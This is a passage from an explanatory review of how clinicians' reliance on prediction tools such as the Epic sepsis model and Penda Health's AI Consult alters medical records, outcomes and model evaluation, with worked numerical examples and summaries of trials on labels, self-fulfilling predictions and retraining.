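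Now suppose that doctors suspect sepsis in 80% of the patients who will develop it and 10% of the others, regardless of the model's first score. They order tests for the patients they suspect, and the results always raise the score to high. An evaluation based on these later scores gives an AUC of about 0.77, and the improvement comes entirely from the doctors' judgement.

If doctors start to wait for the alert before ordering tests, the model loses this help:

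| Doctors who wait for the alert | Sensitivity, later scores | Unaffected patients scored low | AUC, later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 63% | 0.77 |
| Half | 70% | 66.5% | 0.68 |
| All | 50% | 70% | 0.60 |

The AUC based on scores from before anyone acted is 0.60 in every row, because the model hasn't changed. In the last row, half of the patients with sepsis get neither an alert nor an early test. A hospital that adopted this model because of its AUC of 0.77 would be relying on clinical suspicion that the model might then displace.

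The real Epic model's AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.88 in the studies mentioned earlier, which may be partly because the studies differed in which predictions they counted, although patients and definitions of sepsis also differ between hospitals. There is less reason to think clinicians generally wait for Epic's alert, because staff at the health system in the last section acknowledged so few alerts.

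### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best evidence on documentation comes from Penda Health, the clinic group that treated the boy. Its tool, AI Consult, sends visit notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and returns comments. In the first version, introduced in 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Some clinicians saved the tool for complex or unclear cases, so the visits with AI advice were not representative of all visits. Few clinicians asked it to assess their notes. In the month when Penda introduced a prompt for this, clinicians used that prompt and no other in only 1% of the visits in which they consulted the tool.

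In the second version, from January 2025, the model automatically checks what the clinician has written whenever she finishes certain fields and moves on. It returns green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern or red for a serious one. A red result opens a pop-up that she has to acknowledge, but she doesn't have to change her decision. Penda wrote the model's instructions so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert, but was more lenient about incomplete histories because early tests had produced too many alerts. The instructions therefore influence what clinicians record as well as how they treat patients.

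*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes Penda's test of this version in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool, which left 57 with it and 49 without it. The tool also ran invisibly for the clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which alerts they would have received. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its authors work for OpenAI or Penda.

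The first month was for learning and technical repairs. From March, Penda added the coaching and comparisons between colleagues mentioned in the last section. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the whole study without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, they found fewer errors in the visits with AI:

| | Relative fall in errors (95% interval) | Visits with an error, no AI | Visits with an error, AI |
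|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22–41%) | about 28% | about 19% |
| Investigations | 10% (1–19%) | about 35% | about 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24%) | about 35% | about 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18%) | about 57% | about 49% |

(The last two columns are calculations from the relative falls and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.)

At first, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one red answer, even though only one group could see the alerts. After the repairs and coaching, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

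Clinicians also learned to avoid red alerts before they appeared. The share of visits in which the model's first answer in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. The same model checked both groups, so changes to its instructions can't easily explain the difference.

### Better care, better notes or fewer red alerts?

A fall in red alerts could mean that clinicians were treating patients better, writing more down, or learning how to avoid triggering the alerts. Evidence from Nairobi supports all three.

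The evidence is strongest for better notes. Notes in the AI group averaged about 500 characters at the start and 600 at the end, compared with 400 and 490 in the other group. Errors in history and examination fell the most, which fits with fuller notes, although clinicians may also have asked more questions. A clinician who has always asked about vomiting but now writes down the answer will trigger fewer alerts while giving the same care. One clinician in the study reported a "ripple effect" on the notes of colleagues without the tool.

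Some of the improvement was probably in the care itself, because the raters found fewer inappropriate medicines in the AI group and a prescription usually determines what the patient takes. The model's treatment alerts also corresponded to the physicians' judgements. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the model's final answer about treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green.

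For investigations, the colours were almost useless as a measure of quality. Physicians found errors in 29% of visits that ended red, 33% that ended yellow and 31% that ended green. A clinician who changed her test orders until the light turned green may have gained nothing, and one who took green to mean her testing was adequate would often have been wrong.

Adaptation to the tool is harder to measure. The model runs when a clinician leaves a field, so if she learns to finish typing before clicking elsewhere, the model's first response is less likely to be red, even if her medical knowledge hasn't improved. Penda also coached staff to write their notes during the visit, because some had been entering prescriptions after the patient had left for the pharmacy. The change gave staff a chance to act on the advice, but also altered when data entered the record.

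The researchers also had two other OpenAI models rate the visits. By GPT-4.1's ratings, history errors fell by 47% and treatment errors by 22%, compared with 32% and 13% by the physicians' ratings. The paper mentions Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it, as a possible reason. Clinicians who had learned to write notes that one language model accepted may also have been writing notes that another would rate well. The physicians' ratings are therefore safer evidence, though they too were based on the notes, and pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

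Patients' own reports are not enough to answer the question. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or dying. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

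After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). WEMU reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The trial's result is compatible with a moderate benefit or none. A co-author told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

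The notes did improve again. Independent Kenyan physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the note higher when clinicians had the tool. The trial offered no extra incentives to follow the alerts. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, the physicians considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully only 20% of the time and partly 57%.

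The trial may understate what clinicians learn from the tool. It began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, and many clinicians in both groups had probably already used one version of the tool or the other. If they kept the habits they formed then, the groups would have been more alike from the start.

The change in notes matters to anyone using Penda's records, whether or not patients benefited. Fewer patients in the AI group were recorded as at risk of type 2 diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool identified some patients as already having diabetes, which moved them to a different category. The difference was small and could be due to chance, since the researchers made many comparisons. But if their explanation is right, the number of patients recorded as at risk fell without any change in patients' blood sugar.

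### When the label copies the prediction

A model's predictions are especially likely to influence the labels when the person who sees the prediction also writes the diagnosis. Suppose a model reads 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia. It flags 80 of those 100 and 120 of the other 900, so it is right 860 times and its true accuracy is 86%. A radiologist sees the model's answer for each X-ray before writing her report, and the hospital uses her report as the label.

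Assume for the moment that she would always be right on her own and always agrees with the model when it is right. Only her response to its 140 errors varies:

| Model errors she accepts | Wrong labels | Recorded pneumonia cases | Measured PPV | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 40% | 86% |
| 50% | 70 | 150 | 70% | 93% |
| 100% | 140 | 200 | 100% | 100% |

Each error she accepts counts as a correct prediction. If she accepts them all, the hospital will conclude that its model is perfect, even though 140 patients have the wrong diagnosis. Recorded pneumonia cases also double, because the model's false alarms outnumber its missed cases. These acceptance rates are plausible, since the least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were right only about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

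Radiologists also reject correct answers, which makes the model look worse. If *p* is the model's true accuracy, *a* the share of its errors that the radiologist accepts and *r* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly rejects, then:

measured accuracy = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

With *p* at 86%, *r* at 5% and *a* at 50%, the measured accuracy is about 89%. If *a* were 31%, the two kinds of mistake would cancel out and the measured accuracy would equal the true 86%, even though about 86 of the 1,000 labels would be wrong. A plausible accuracy figure therefore doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct.

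The closest field evidence of copying comes from the first version of AI Consult. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They judged that 115 of the AI's responses contained harmful advice, and that the final record fully or partly reflected 67 of these (58%). Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Clinicians changed their notes because of the AI in only 38% of all the visits, so they may have accepted harmful advice more readily than good advice.

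That comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because clinicians may have made some of the same errors on their own. In 37 cases, the harmful response left out an important possible diagnosis, and a clinician could have missed it too without copying the AI. Other clinicians may have planned to give an unsuitable drug before the AI recommended it. Only 17 of the harmful responses (about 1% of the visits reviewed) contained a wrong diagnosis, so even if clinicians had copied every one, the effect on Penda's diagnosis labels would have been small. Copying could affect the labels much more with an AI that reads medical images, because its whole output is a diagnosis.

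Copying can also correct a record. In one visit, a clinician had diagnosed a 25-year-old woman with a simple inflammation of the nose. The AI flagged signs of anaemia in her blood count, and the clinician added anaemia to the record. Her blood result did not change, but she would now count as a case of anaemia.

### Labels from clinicians who have lost practice

A tool could affect labels even when it is switched off, if clinicians lose skill by using it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which endoscopists look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

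Clinicians have higher detection rates while they are using AI. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, AI raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another trial, of 1,058 patients, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics began using it routinely. According to Sánchez, the adenoma detection rate in these unaided examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. We would expect such a fall if endoscopists had come to depend on the tool to find adenomas.

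A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas, especially if staff chose when to use it. Workloads or staff may also have changed. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation, and the study is the only one of its kind among the nine he appraises in detail. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but without a replication we can't say how much of it was lost skill or how long such a loss would last.

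If the whole drop in adenoma detection was due to lost skill, endoscopists would record adenomas in 224 of every 1,000 patients examined without AI, instead of 284. The other 60 would be wrongly recorded as having a clear bowel. A new model that correctly marked their adenomas would be scored as making 60 false positives. Developers who wanted labels unaffected by AI might choose these examinations because they were done without it. Nobody has yet shown a model being affected in this way.

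The red alerts in Nairobi suggest the opposite, since clinicians' first answers, given before the tool commented, came to contain fewer mistakes. A tool that explains what is missing from a note may teach more than one that marks a spot on a screen. But Penda measured those answers while clinicians still had the tool, so the study can't show how they would have worked after losing it.

### Which changes clinicians notice

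Hospitals have traditionally relied on user complaints to find out that a model is failing. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, suggest that users can catch abrupt shifts, such as an input that goes missing after a software update. Users can also notice when a prediction starts arriving too late to be useful, which a measure of accuracy would not show.

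Gradual changes are harder to see from the bedside. A nurse is unlikely to notice that sepsis has become slightly more common over a year. Sánchez cites a deployed sepsis model whose predicted risks gradually became less accurate without anyone noticing in routine use. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend automatic monitoring as well, so hospitals can repair a model before its users lose trust in it.

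Copied labels could make both methods fail, because radiologists won't report errors they have accepted, and a monitoring system that compares the model's output with their reports will count those errors as agreement. The system might even raise an alarm because the labels have become more accurate. If the radiologists in the X-ray example went from accepting half of the model's errors to accepting none, the model's measured accuracy would drop from 93% to 86%, and the hospital could wrongly conclude that the model had deteriorated.

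## How does reliance change outcomes and base rates?

A doctor who acts on a prediction can change the course of the patient's illness, whereas a radiologist who copies a model's wrong answer changes only the record. A sepsis alert can lead to antibiotics that prevent the organ failure it warned of, which can make a useful model look inaccurate. A prediction of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment that would have kept the patient alive, and the death can then make a harmful model look accurate. There is little field evidence on how often either happens.

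### Three different risks for one patient

Statisticians describe these effects with potential outcomes, the results a patient would have under different treatments. Feng and colleagues write *Y*(0) for the outcome under standard care alone and *Y*(1) for the outcome when an additional intervention is added to it. The hospital sees only one of the two for each patient. If an alert prompts antibiotics and the patient stays well, the record contains *Y*(1), and *Y*(0) remains unknown.

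Usual care is not the same as no treatment. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of cardiovascular risk in New Zealand primary care, treats the output of a standard model as the risk without intervention. It acknowledges that this is really the risk under usual care, because many patients in the data started treatment during follow-up (known as treatment drop-in).

The difference between risk under current care and risk without treatment can mislead a doctor who is deciding whether to treat. Suppose 60% of patients with obviously severe infections would develop septic shock without early antibiotics. Doctors recognise and treat 90% of them, and treatment halves the risk, so 33% develop shock. Patients whose infections look milder have a 35% risk without early antibiotics, and none of them are treated early, so 35% develop shock. A model trained on these records will rate the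 milder-looking patients as slightly more likely to develop shock than the severe ones.

The 33% figure correctly describes what will happen if doctors carry on as before, but using it as a reason to withhold antibiotics would be dangerous. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, warn of this mistake, in which a model classes high-risk patients as low-risk because doctors treated similar patients in the past. They argue that a model meant to guide treatment should primarily estimate the "treatment-naïve" risk, the risk if nobody intervenes. Estimating this is much harder than ordinary prediction because the data seldom include many severely ill patients whom doctors left untreated.

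### When treatment prevents the predicted event

A confounding medical intervention adds a third risk, which is the patient's remaining risk after a prediction has prompted treatment. Feng and colleagues cite Paxton and colleagues (2013) as an early description of the problem. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) extends it to models in everyday use. When clinicians respond to predictions, patients' outcomes should change, so new data will no longer match the data used to build the model. A model that does more to improve outcomes will therefore appear to get worse faster.

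An invented example gives a sense of the size of the effect. Of 1,000 patients, 200 would have a harmful event under usual care. A model flags 300 patients, including 150 of those 200. An extra treatment prevents half of the events in patients who receive it. Clinicians give it only to flagged patients, and they choose which flagged patients to treat without regard to true risk.

| Flagged patients treated | Events among flagged | All events | Base rate | PPV | Sensitivity |
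|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 200 | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 135 | 185 | 18.5% | 45% | 73% |
| 80% | 90 | 140 | 14% | 30% | 64% |
| All | 75 | 125 | 12.5% | 25% | 60% |

The same model flags the same patients in every row. When clinicians treat 80% of them, they prevent 60 events, and those 60 patients now count as false positives. Sensitivity also falls, because the 50 events among unflagged patients still happen and make up a larger share of the total. If the hospital judged the model by these numbers alone, it might switch off a tool that was preventing nearly a third of all events.

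The model appears even less accurate when clinicians are good at choosing which flagged patients to treat. If they treated a random half of the flagged patients, the PPV would fall to 37.5%. If they instead treated exactly the 150 who were going to have the event, they would prevent twice as many events with the same number of treatments, and the PPV would fall to 25%.

Two doctors on the same ward could also form different opinions of the same tool. If their patients are alike and one doctor treats 80% of those flagged while the other treats 20%, the first will see a PPV of 30% and the second 45%. The first doctor's greater reliance on the tool leads to better outcomes for patients, but also to more apparent false alarms.

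If a model flagged only patients whom the treatment can't help, its PPV would stay at 50% however many of them clinicians treated, but it would prevent no events. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) examines this problem more generally in a deliberately artificial simulation, where "patients" are points moving along a line and an event occurs when a point crosses a mark. The study scored several models on past data, then ran each in a simulated trial in which its alerts triggered treatment. The usual performance measures did not reflect how many events using a model would prevent.

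Treatment also changes the relation between the model's inputs and the outcome. High blood pressure, for instance, may raise a patient's risk directly. Once clinicians use a risk score, high blood pressure also raises the score, which prompts treatment that lowers the risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes this as a second causal pathway from the patient's characteristics to the outcome. A model retrained on the new records will capture the combined effect of both pathways.

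### Do prevented events lower trust?

A prevented event can look just like a false alarm to a doctor. If she counts patients who stay well after treatment as the tool's mistakes, she may trust it less and treat fewer of the patients it flags. More flagged patients will then have events, the tool will seem accurate again, and her trust may recover.

This cycle is a hypothesis that none of the field studies described so far has observed, and it may not look like a cycle even if it exists. Suppose clinicians in the example treat 80% of flagged patients after a year in which the PPV appeared to be 50%, 20% after a year in which it appeared to be 30%, and proportionate shares in between. They would treat 80% in the first year, 20% in the second, 65% in the third and 31% in the fourth. The swings would shrink until clinicians were treating about 46% every year and seeing a PPV of about 39%. An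 observer would then see what looked like a mediocre tool, with staff following it about half the time. Patients would also have about 26 more events a year than if clinicians had kept treating 80%.

There are good reasons to doubt the first step. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians who watched treated patients recover kept believing the worthless labels that had prompted the treatment. A doctor whose patient improves on antibiotics may likewise conclude that the alert was right. Both prevented events and false alarms in patients who were never ill would then raise her trust. TREWS clinicians who had recently evaluated an alert were more likely to evaluate the next one promptly, which also doesn't suggest disillusionment. Laboratory results can help too, since a positive blood culture shows that the patient had an infection even if she never went into shock.

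An experiment could test the hypothesis by varying only how well the treatment works. Two groups of clinicians would see the same patients and the same alerts, but the treatment would prevent most events for one group and few for the other. If the hypothesis is right, clinicians with the effective treatment would come to trust and follow the alerts less, even though the alerts were equally accurate for both groups.

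To show that treated patients' outcomes change clinicians' reliance on alerts, researchers in a hospital would need each clinician's response to each alert, the outcomes she then saw, and an independent estimate of the patients' risk without treatment. Reliance would have to fall after a run of good outcomes among treated patients and recover after a run of bad ones, while the estimated risk without treatment stayed the same. A fall in reliance alone would be weak evidence, because alert fatigue can also cause it.

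### When a prediction helps to cause the outcome

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. A high predicted risk of readmission may prompt extra follow-up that keeps the patient at home, which makes the prediction self-defeating. A high predicted risk of death may become self-fulfilling if it leads a team to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care and the patient then dies.

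Suppose a model predicts that 100 intensive care patients will die, and 70 of them would die even with full treatment. Doctors withdraw life support from some of the 100 without being able to tell which 30 would survive, and every patient taken off it dies. If they withdraw it from 20 patients, 76 of the 100 will die. If they withdraw it from 80, 94 will die, including 24 who would have lived with full treatment. The model's positive predictive value (PPV) therefore rises from 70% with no withdrawals to 94% with 80.

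Experience would only strengthen the doctors' trust in such a model, because they would almost never see a patient survive after it had predicted death. The example is exaggerated, since real teams also consider the patient's wishes and the life she could expect afterwards, and few would withdraw treatment based on a score alone.

Milder cases of self-fulfilling prediction are more plausible. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) mentions the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use partly to spare patients with a poor prognosis from aggressive treatment. This is sensible if treatment is futile for those patients, but a prediction of short survival can't establish that, because the treatment may be helping and they would then die even sooner without it.

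### Good discrimination, worse outcomes

van Amsterdam and colleagues develop the argument with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy, because of its side effects. The centre builds a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients it expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited and still treats those who don't.

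With some invented numbers, we can follow what happens to the AUC, the usual measure of discrimination (how well a model separates patients with the outcome from those without it). Suppose there are 500 patients of each type:

| | Alive at six months, fast-growing | Alive at six months, slow-growing | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 40% | 60% | 500 | 0.60 |
| After: half of fast-growing untreated | 30% | 60% | 550 | 0.65 |
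| After: all fast-growing untreated | 20% | 60% | 600 | 0.71 |

Patients with fast-growing tumours were already doing worse than other patients. Taking away their treatment widens that gap, so tumour growth becomes a better predictor of who will die. The centre could report that its model's performance had improved in use, even though 100 more patients had died. In the middle row, doctors ignore the model for half of the patients it would have denied treatment. This would avoid half of the extra deaths, but the model would appear to perform less well.

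The formal result rests on strong simplifying assumptions. The model uses one feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth. Before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they follow its threshold exactly, and the mix of patients stays the same. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that under these conditions some models will harm patients and yet have an AUC at least as high as before. They also work out what a change in AUC means in each situation:

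| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | High-risk patients only | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook only | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy centre is in the last row. The example with 1,000 patients resembles the first row, and its AUC (treating the flag as the model's whole output) falls from 0.78 to 0.70 when clinicians treat 80% of flagged patients. So a falling AUC can be good or bad news, and we can't tell which without knowing whom doctors treated before they had the model. The model's accuracy on past patients doesn't help us tell, because the conditions for harm don't depend on it.

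This table is hard to apply to a real ward, where doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, they follow predictions only some of the time, and the patients change. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects. Some of these models had a rise in AUC of more than 0.1. These results make the danger plausible but don't show how common it is.

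Checking calibration after deployment would have revealed the problem with the radiotherapy model, which predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

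That conclusion goes too far. If the centre had instead stopped radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours, where it did nothing for survival, survival would be unchanged and the model would stay calibrated. But 500 patients would have avoided the side effects, which was the purpose of the policy. The theorem still shows that lasting calibration is not proof that a model is helping patients to live longer.

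### The notation of performative prediction

Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions are both cases of performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced as a problem for machine learning in 2020. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the work since then. A model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, are written θ. Deploying the model produces a distribution of data, D(θ). If *z* is one patient's data and the loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how wrong the model is about that patient, the performative risk is the expected loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

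PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary training, developers change θ while the distribution stays fixed. Here, changing θ also changes the patients' data, so a model can be "best" in two ways. A stable model has the lowest expected loss of any model on the distribution D(θ) that it produces, so retraining on that data would give the same model again. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, where each candidate is judged on the distribution it would itself produce. In general, neither property implies the other.

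A small example shows the difference. Half of a group of patients will have an event if untreated, and treatment halves the risk. The model gives every patient the same predicted risk θ, and clinicians treat a share of patients equal to θ, so a prediction of 40% leads them to treat 40%. The actual risk is then 0.5 − 0.25θ. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none), the results are as follows:

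| Prediction and share treated | Actual risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct before use) | 37.5% | 0.2500 |
| 40% (stable) | 40% | 0.2400 |
| 41.7% (optimal) | 39.6% | 0.2396 |
| 100% | 25% | 0.7500 |

The stable model predicts 40%, and 40% of patients have the event. The optimal model slightly exaggerates the risk, so a few more patients get treated. This moves the actual risk further from 50% and makes outcomes a little easier to predict. Of the predictions in the table, 100% is best for patients because everyone would be treated, but it has by far the largest loss. Stability and optimality don't take health into account unless the developers include it in the loss.

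When predictions are self-fulfilling, minimising a model's loss can increase deaths. Suppose half of a group would die with full treatment, and doctors withdraw treatment from a share of the group equal to the predicted death rate. Everyone whose treatment is withdrawn dies. A model that predicts death for everyone would then cause everyone to die and have a loss of zero, so it would be both stable and optimal. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) derive the general pattern for a simple model of this sort in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. The expected loss is the prediction's squared error plus the remaining uncertainty in the outcome, so a developer who minimises performative risk has a reason to reduce that uncertainty. When outcomes move in the same direction as predictions, that means pushing the base rate towards 0% or 100%.

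The notation D(θ) hides individual reliance because it treats the response to a model as a property of the model. But the same sepsis score produces different data on a ward where nurses act on it than on one where they silence it. We could write D(θ, *r*), with *r* for reliance. If clinicians in the example lost some trust and treated half as many patients as before, the 40% prediction would lead them to treat 20%. Then 45% of patients would have the event, and the model would no longer be stable, even though neither it nor the patients had changed.

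Reliance also depends on clinicians' experience with earlier models. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the basic setup has no memory, so the data respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But clinicians remember the previous model, and Feng and colleagues include experience with the algorithm among the influences on treatment decisions. Accounting for that experience requires one of the later "stateful" versions of the theory. A hospital that replaces a bad sepsis model with a good one may get little benefit at first, because its nurses have learned to ignore sepsis alerts.

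### Are other causes of drift larger?

Many things besides reliance change outcomes, and they arguably matter more in practice. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how several models of hospital-acquired kidney injury went out of date. Researchers fitted the models to the records of US veterans admitted in 2003, then tested them on admissions up to 2012. The share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk, although their AUCs stayed at about 0.75.

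Among 317,292 heart operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Over the same period, patients were recorded as increasingly old and sick, and the average risk predicted by EuroSCORE, a model of death after cardiac surgery, rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. EuroSCORE predicted about 1.4 times as many deaths as occurred at the start of the period and 2.7 times as many by the end.

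Overestimation is poor evidence that a model has prevented anything. The kidney models and EuroSCORE both predicted more events than occurred, as self-defeating predictions would. But the kidney models were tested on old records, so clinicians had not been acting on their predictions. Surgeons may have known their patients' EuroSCOREs, and the score could have influenced whom they chose to operate on, but improvements in anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare are a more natural explanation for most of the fall in mortality.

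Differences between hospitals can change the ratio of actual to predicted outcomes more than clinicians' reliance on a model does. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from Covid-19 that researchers tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, there were 0.65 deaths for every death predicted, and the expected range in a new setting was 0.23 to 1.89. In the example with 1,000 patients, treating 80% of those flagged lowers the ratio only to 0.70, even assuming a very good treatment and clinicians who follow the model very closely.

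At most hospitals, alerts probably change base rates little, because clinicians act on few of them and those actions add little to usual care. At one health system, staff acknowledged 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts. If 13% of flagged patients received a treatment that prevented half of events, a base rate of 20% among flagged patients would fall to about 19%. Usual care already includes antibiotics for patients who are clearly septic, so an alert can at best speed up treatment for some of them and add it for a few others.

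Randomised trials give the clearest field evidence, because an epidemic or a change of staff should affect both groups about equally. In Nairobi, the later trial of AI Consult included more than 9,000 patients, but any effect on treatment failures was too small to detect. Mortality was lower when clinicians promptly confirmed TREWS alerts, which suggests a larger effect, but that study was not randomised.

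On this evidence, a hospital whose model has begun to overestimate risk should first check for changes in its patients, laboratory or standard of care. The effects of reliance still matter, however. They grow as the treatment improves and staff become more willing to use it, so they should be largest where a tool helps patients most.

They are also concentrated in the patients whom the model flags, so they can be hard to see in an average over the whole hospital. If the 100 intensive care patients in the earlier example were among 10,000 admissions, the 24 avoidable deaths would raise the hospital's mortality by 0.24 percentage points. Mortality in the heart surgery records fell by 1.3 points over the decade, and a decline of that size could easily mask such an increase.

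## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has influenced?

A model that predicts deaths in intensive care goes out of date as patients, treatments and record systems change, so it is usually retrained on newer records. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) call such updates necessary but warn that they may introduce new risks. One risk is that the newer records contain the effects of the old model. The retrained model will tend to overestimate the risk of death for some patients if doctors gave up on similar patients whose risk the old model had overestimated, and to underestimate it if doctors saved patients who had been correctly flagged as likely to die. Most evidence on the size of these errors comes from simulations, in which researchers decide how closely clinicians follow the model.

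### False alarms that become deaths

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated models whose false alarms come true. They used records of 31,269 patients who had stayed at least 48 hours, taken from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. About 10% of these patients died. The models predicted death from 47 features, such as heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results.

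In their scenario, a doctor who believes a prediction of death gives the patient palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. Deaths that the model misses change nothing, because those patients get full treatment and die anyway. The simulation has six steps:

1. The researchers train a model on early records and set its threshold so that it flags 20% of survivors (an FPR of 0.2).
2. The model makes predictions for a new batch of patients.
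3. Each survivor whom the model wrongly flagged becomes a recorded death with probability γ. All other labels stay the same.
4. The researchers update the model with the altered batch.
5. They choose a new threshold that gives an FPR of 20% on the original training data and the altered batch together.
6. They test the model on separate patients with unaltered labels, then return to step 2.

Adam and colleagues call γ the clinician's trust, but it describes actions and their results, so it is closer to reliance.

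In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 patients, 100 would die even with full treatment. The model correctly flags 60 of them, but it also wrongly flags 20% of the other 900, which is 180 patients.

| γ | Extra deaths | Recorded mortality | Recorded mortality among flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 19% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 144 | 24.4% | 85% |
| 1 | 180 | 28% | 100% |

Training fits a model's predicted risks to the recorded labels as closely as possible. With full treatment, only a quarter of the flagged patients would have died. At a γ of 0.8, 85% of them die in the new records, so the next model learns to predict a risk of about 85% for patients with similar heart rates and blood results. The developers can't correct this by checking the charts for mistakes, because the 144 extra deaths did occur and were recorded correctly.

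### Why the false positive rate rises

The new threshold makes the problem worse. At a γ of 1, only 720 of the 1,000 patients are recorded as survivors, so an FPR of 20% on those labels allows 144 false alarms. But the new model will also flag patients like the 180 who died after losing treatment. It will therefore flag about 324 of another 900 patients who would survive with full treatment, for a true FPR of 36%.

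We can extend this calculation to later updates. Assume that the developers set each threshold on the latest batch alone, and that retraining doesn't change how the model ranks patients. If *f* is the current true FPR, a share γ*f* of the patients who would have survived are recorded as deaths. Flagging 20% of the remaining survivors, plus everyone like the patients who died, gives the next true FPR:

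next *f* = 0.2 + 0.8γ*f*

| γ | At the start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 28% | 31% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 33% | 41% | 52% | 56% |
| 1 | 20% | 36% | 49% | 74% | 100% |

This is much simpler than the simulation, which also used the original training data to set the threshold, but it shows why the developers might notice nothing. The FPR on their own records is 20% after every update, and the AUC stays the same because it depends only on the ranking.

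Adam and colleagues found this pattern in a logistic regression model, a simple formula that adds up weighted features. They shuffled the records to remove changes over time and updated the model repeatedly. Its false positive rate on the test patients kept rising and its calibration got worse, while its AUC remained stable.

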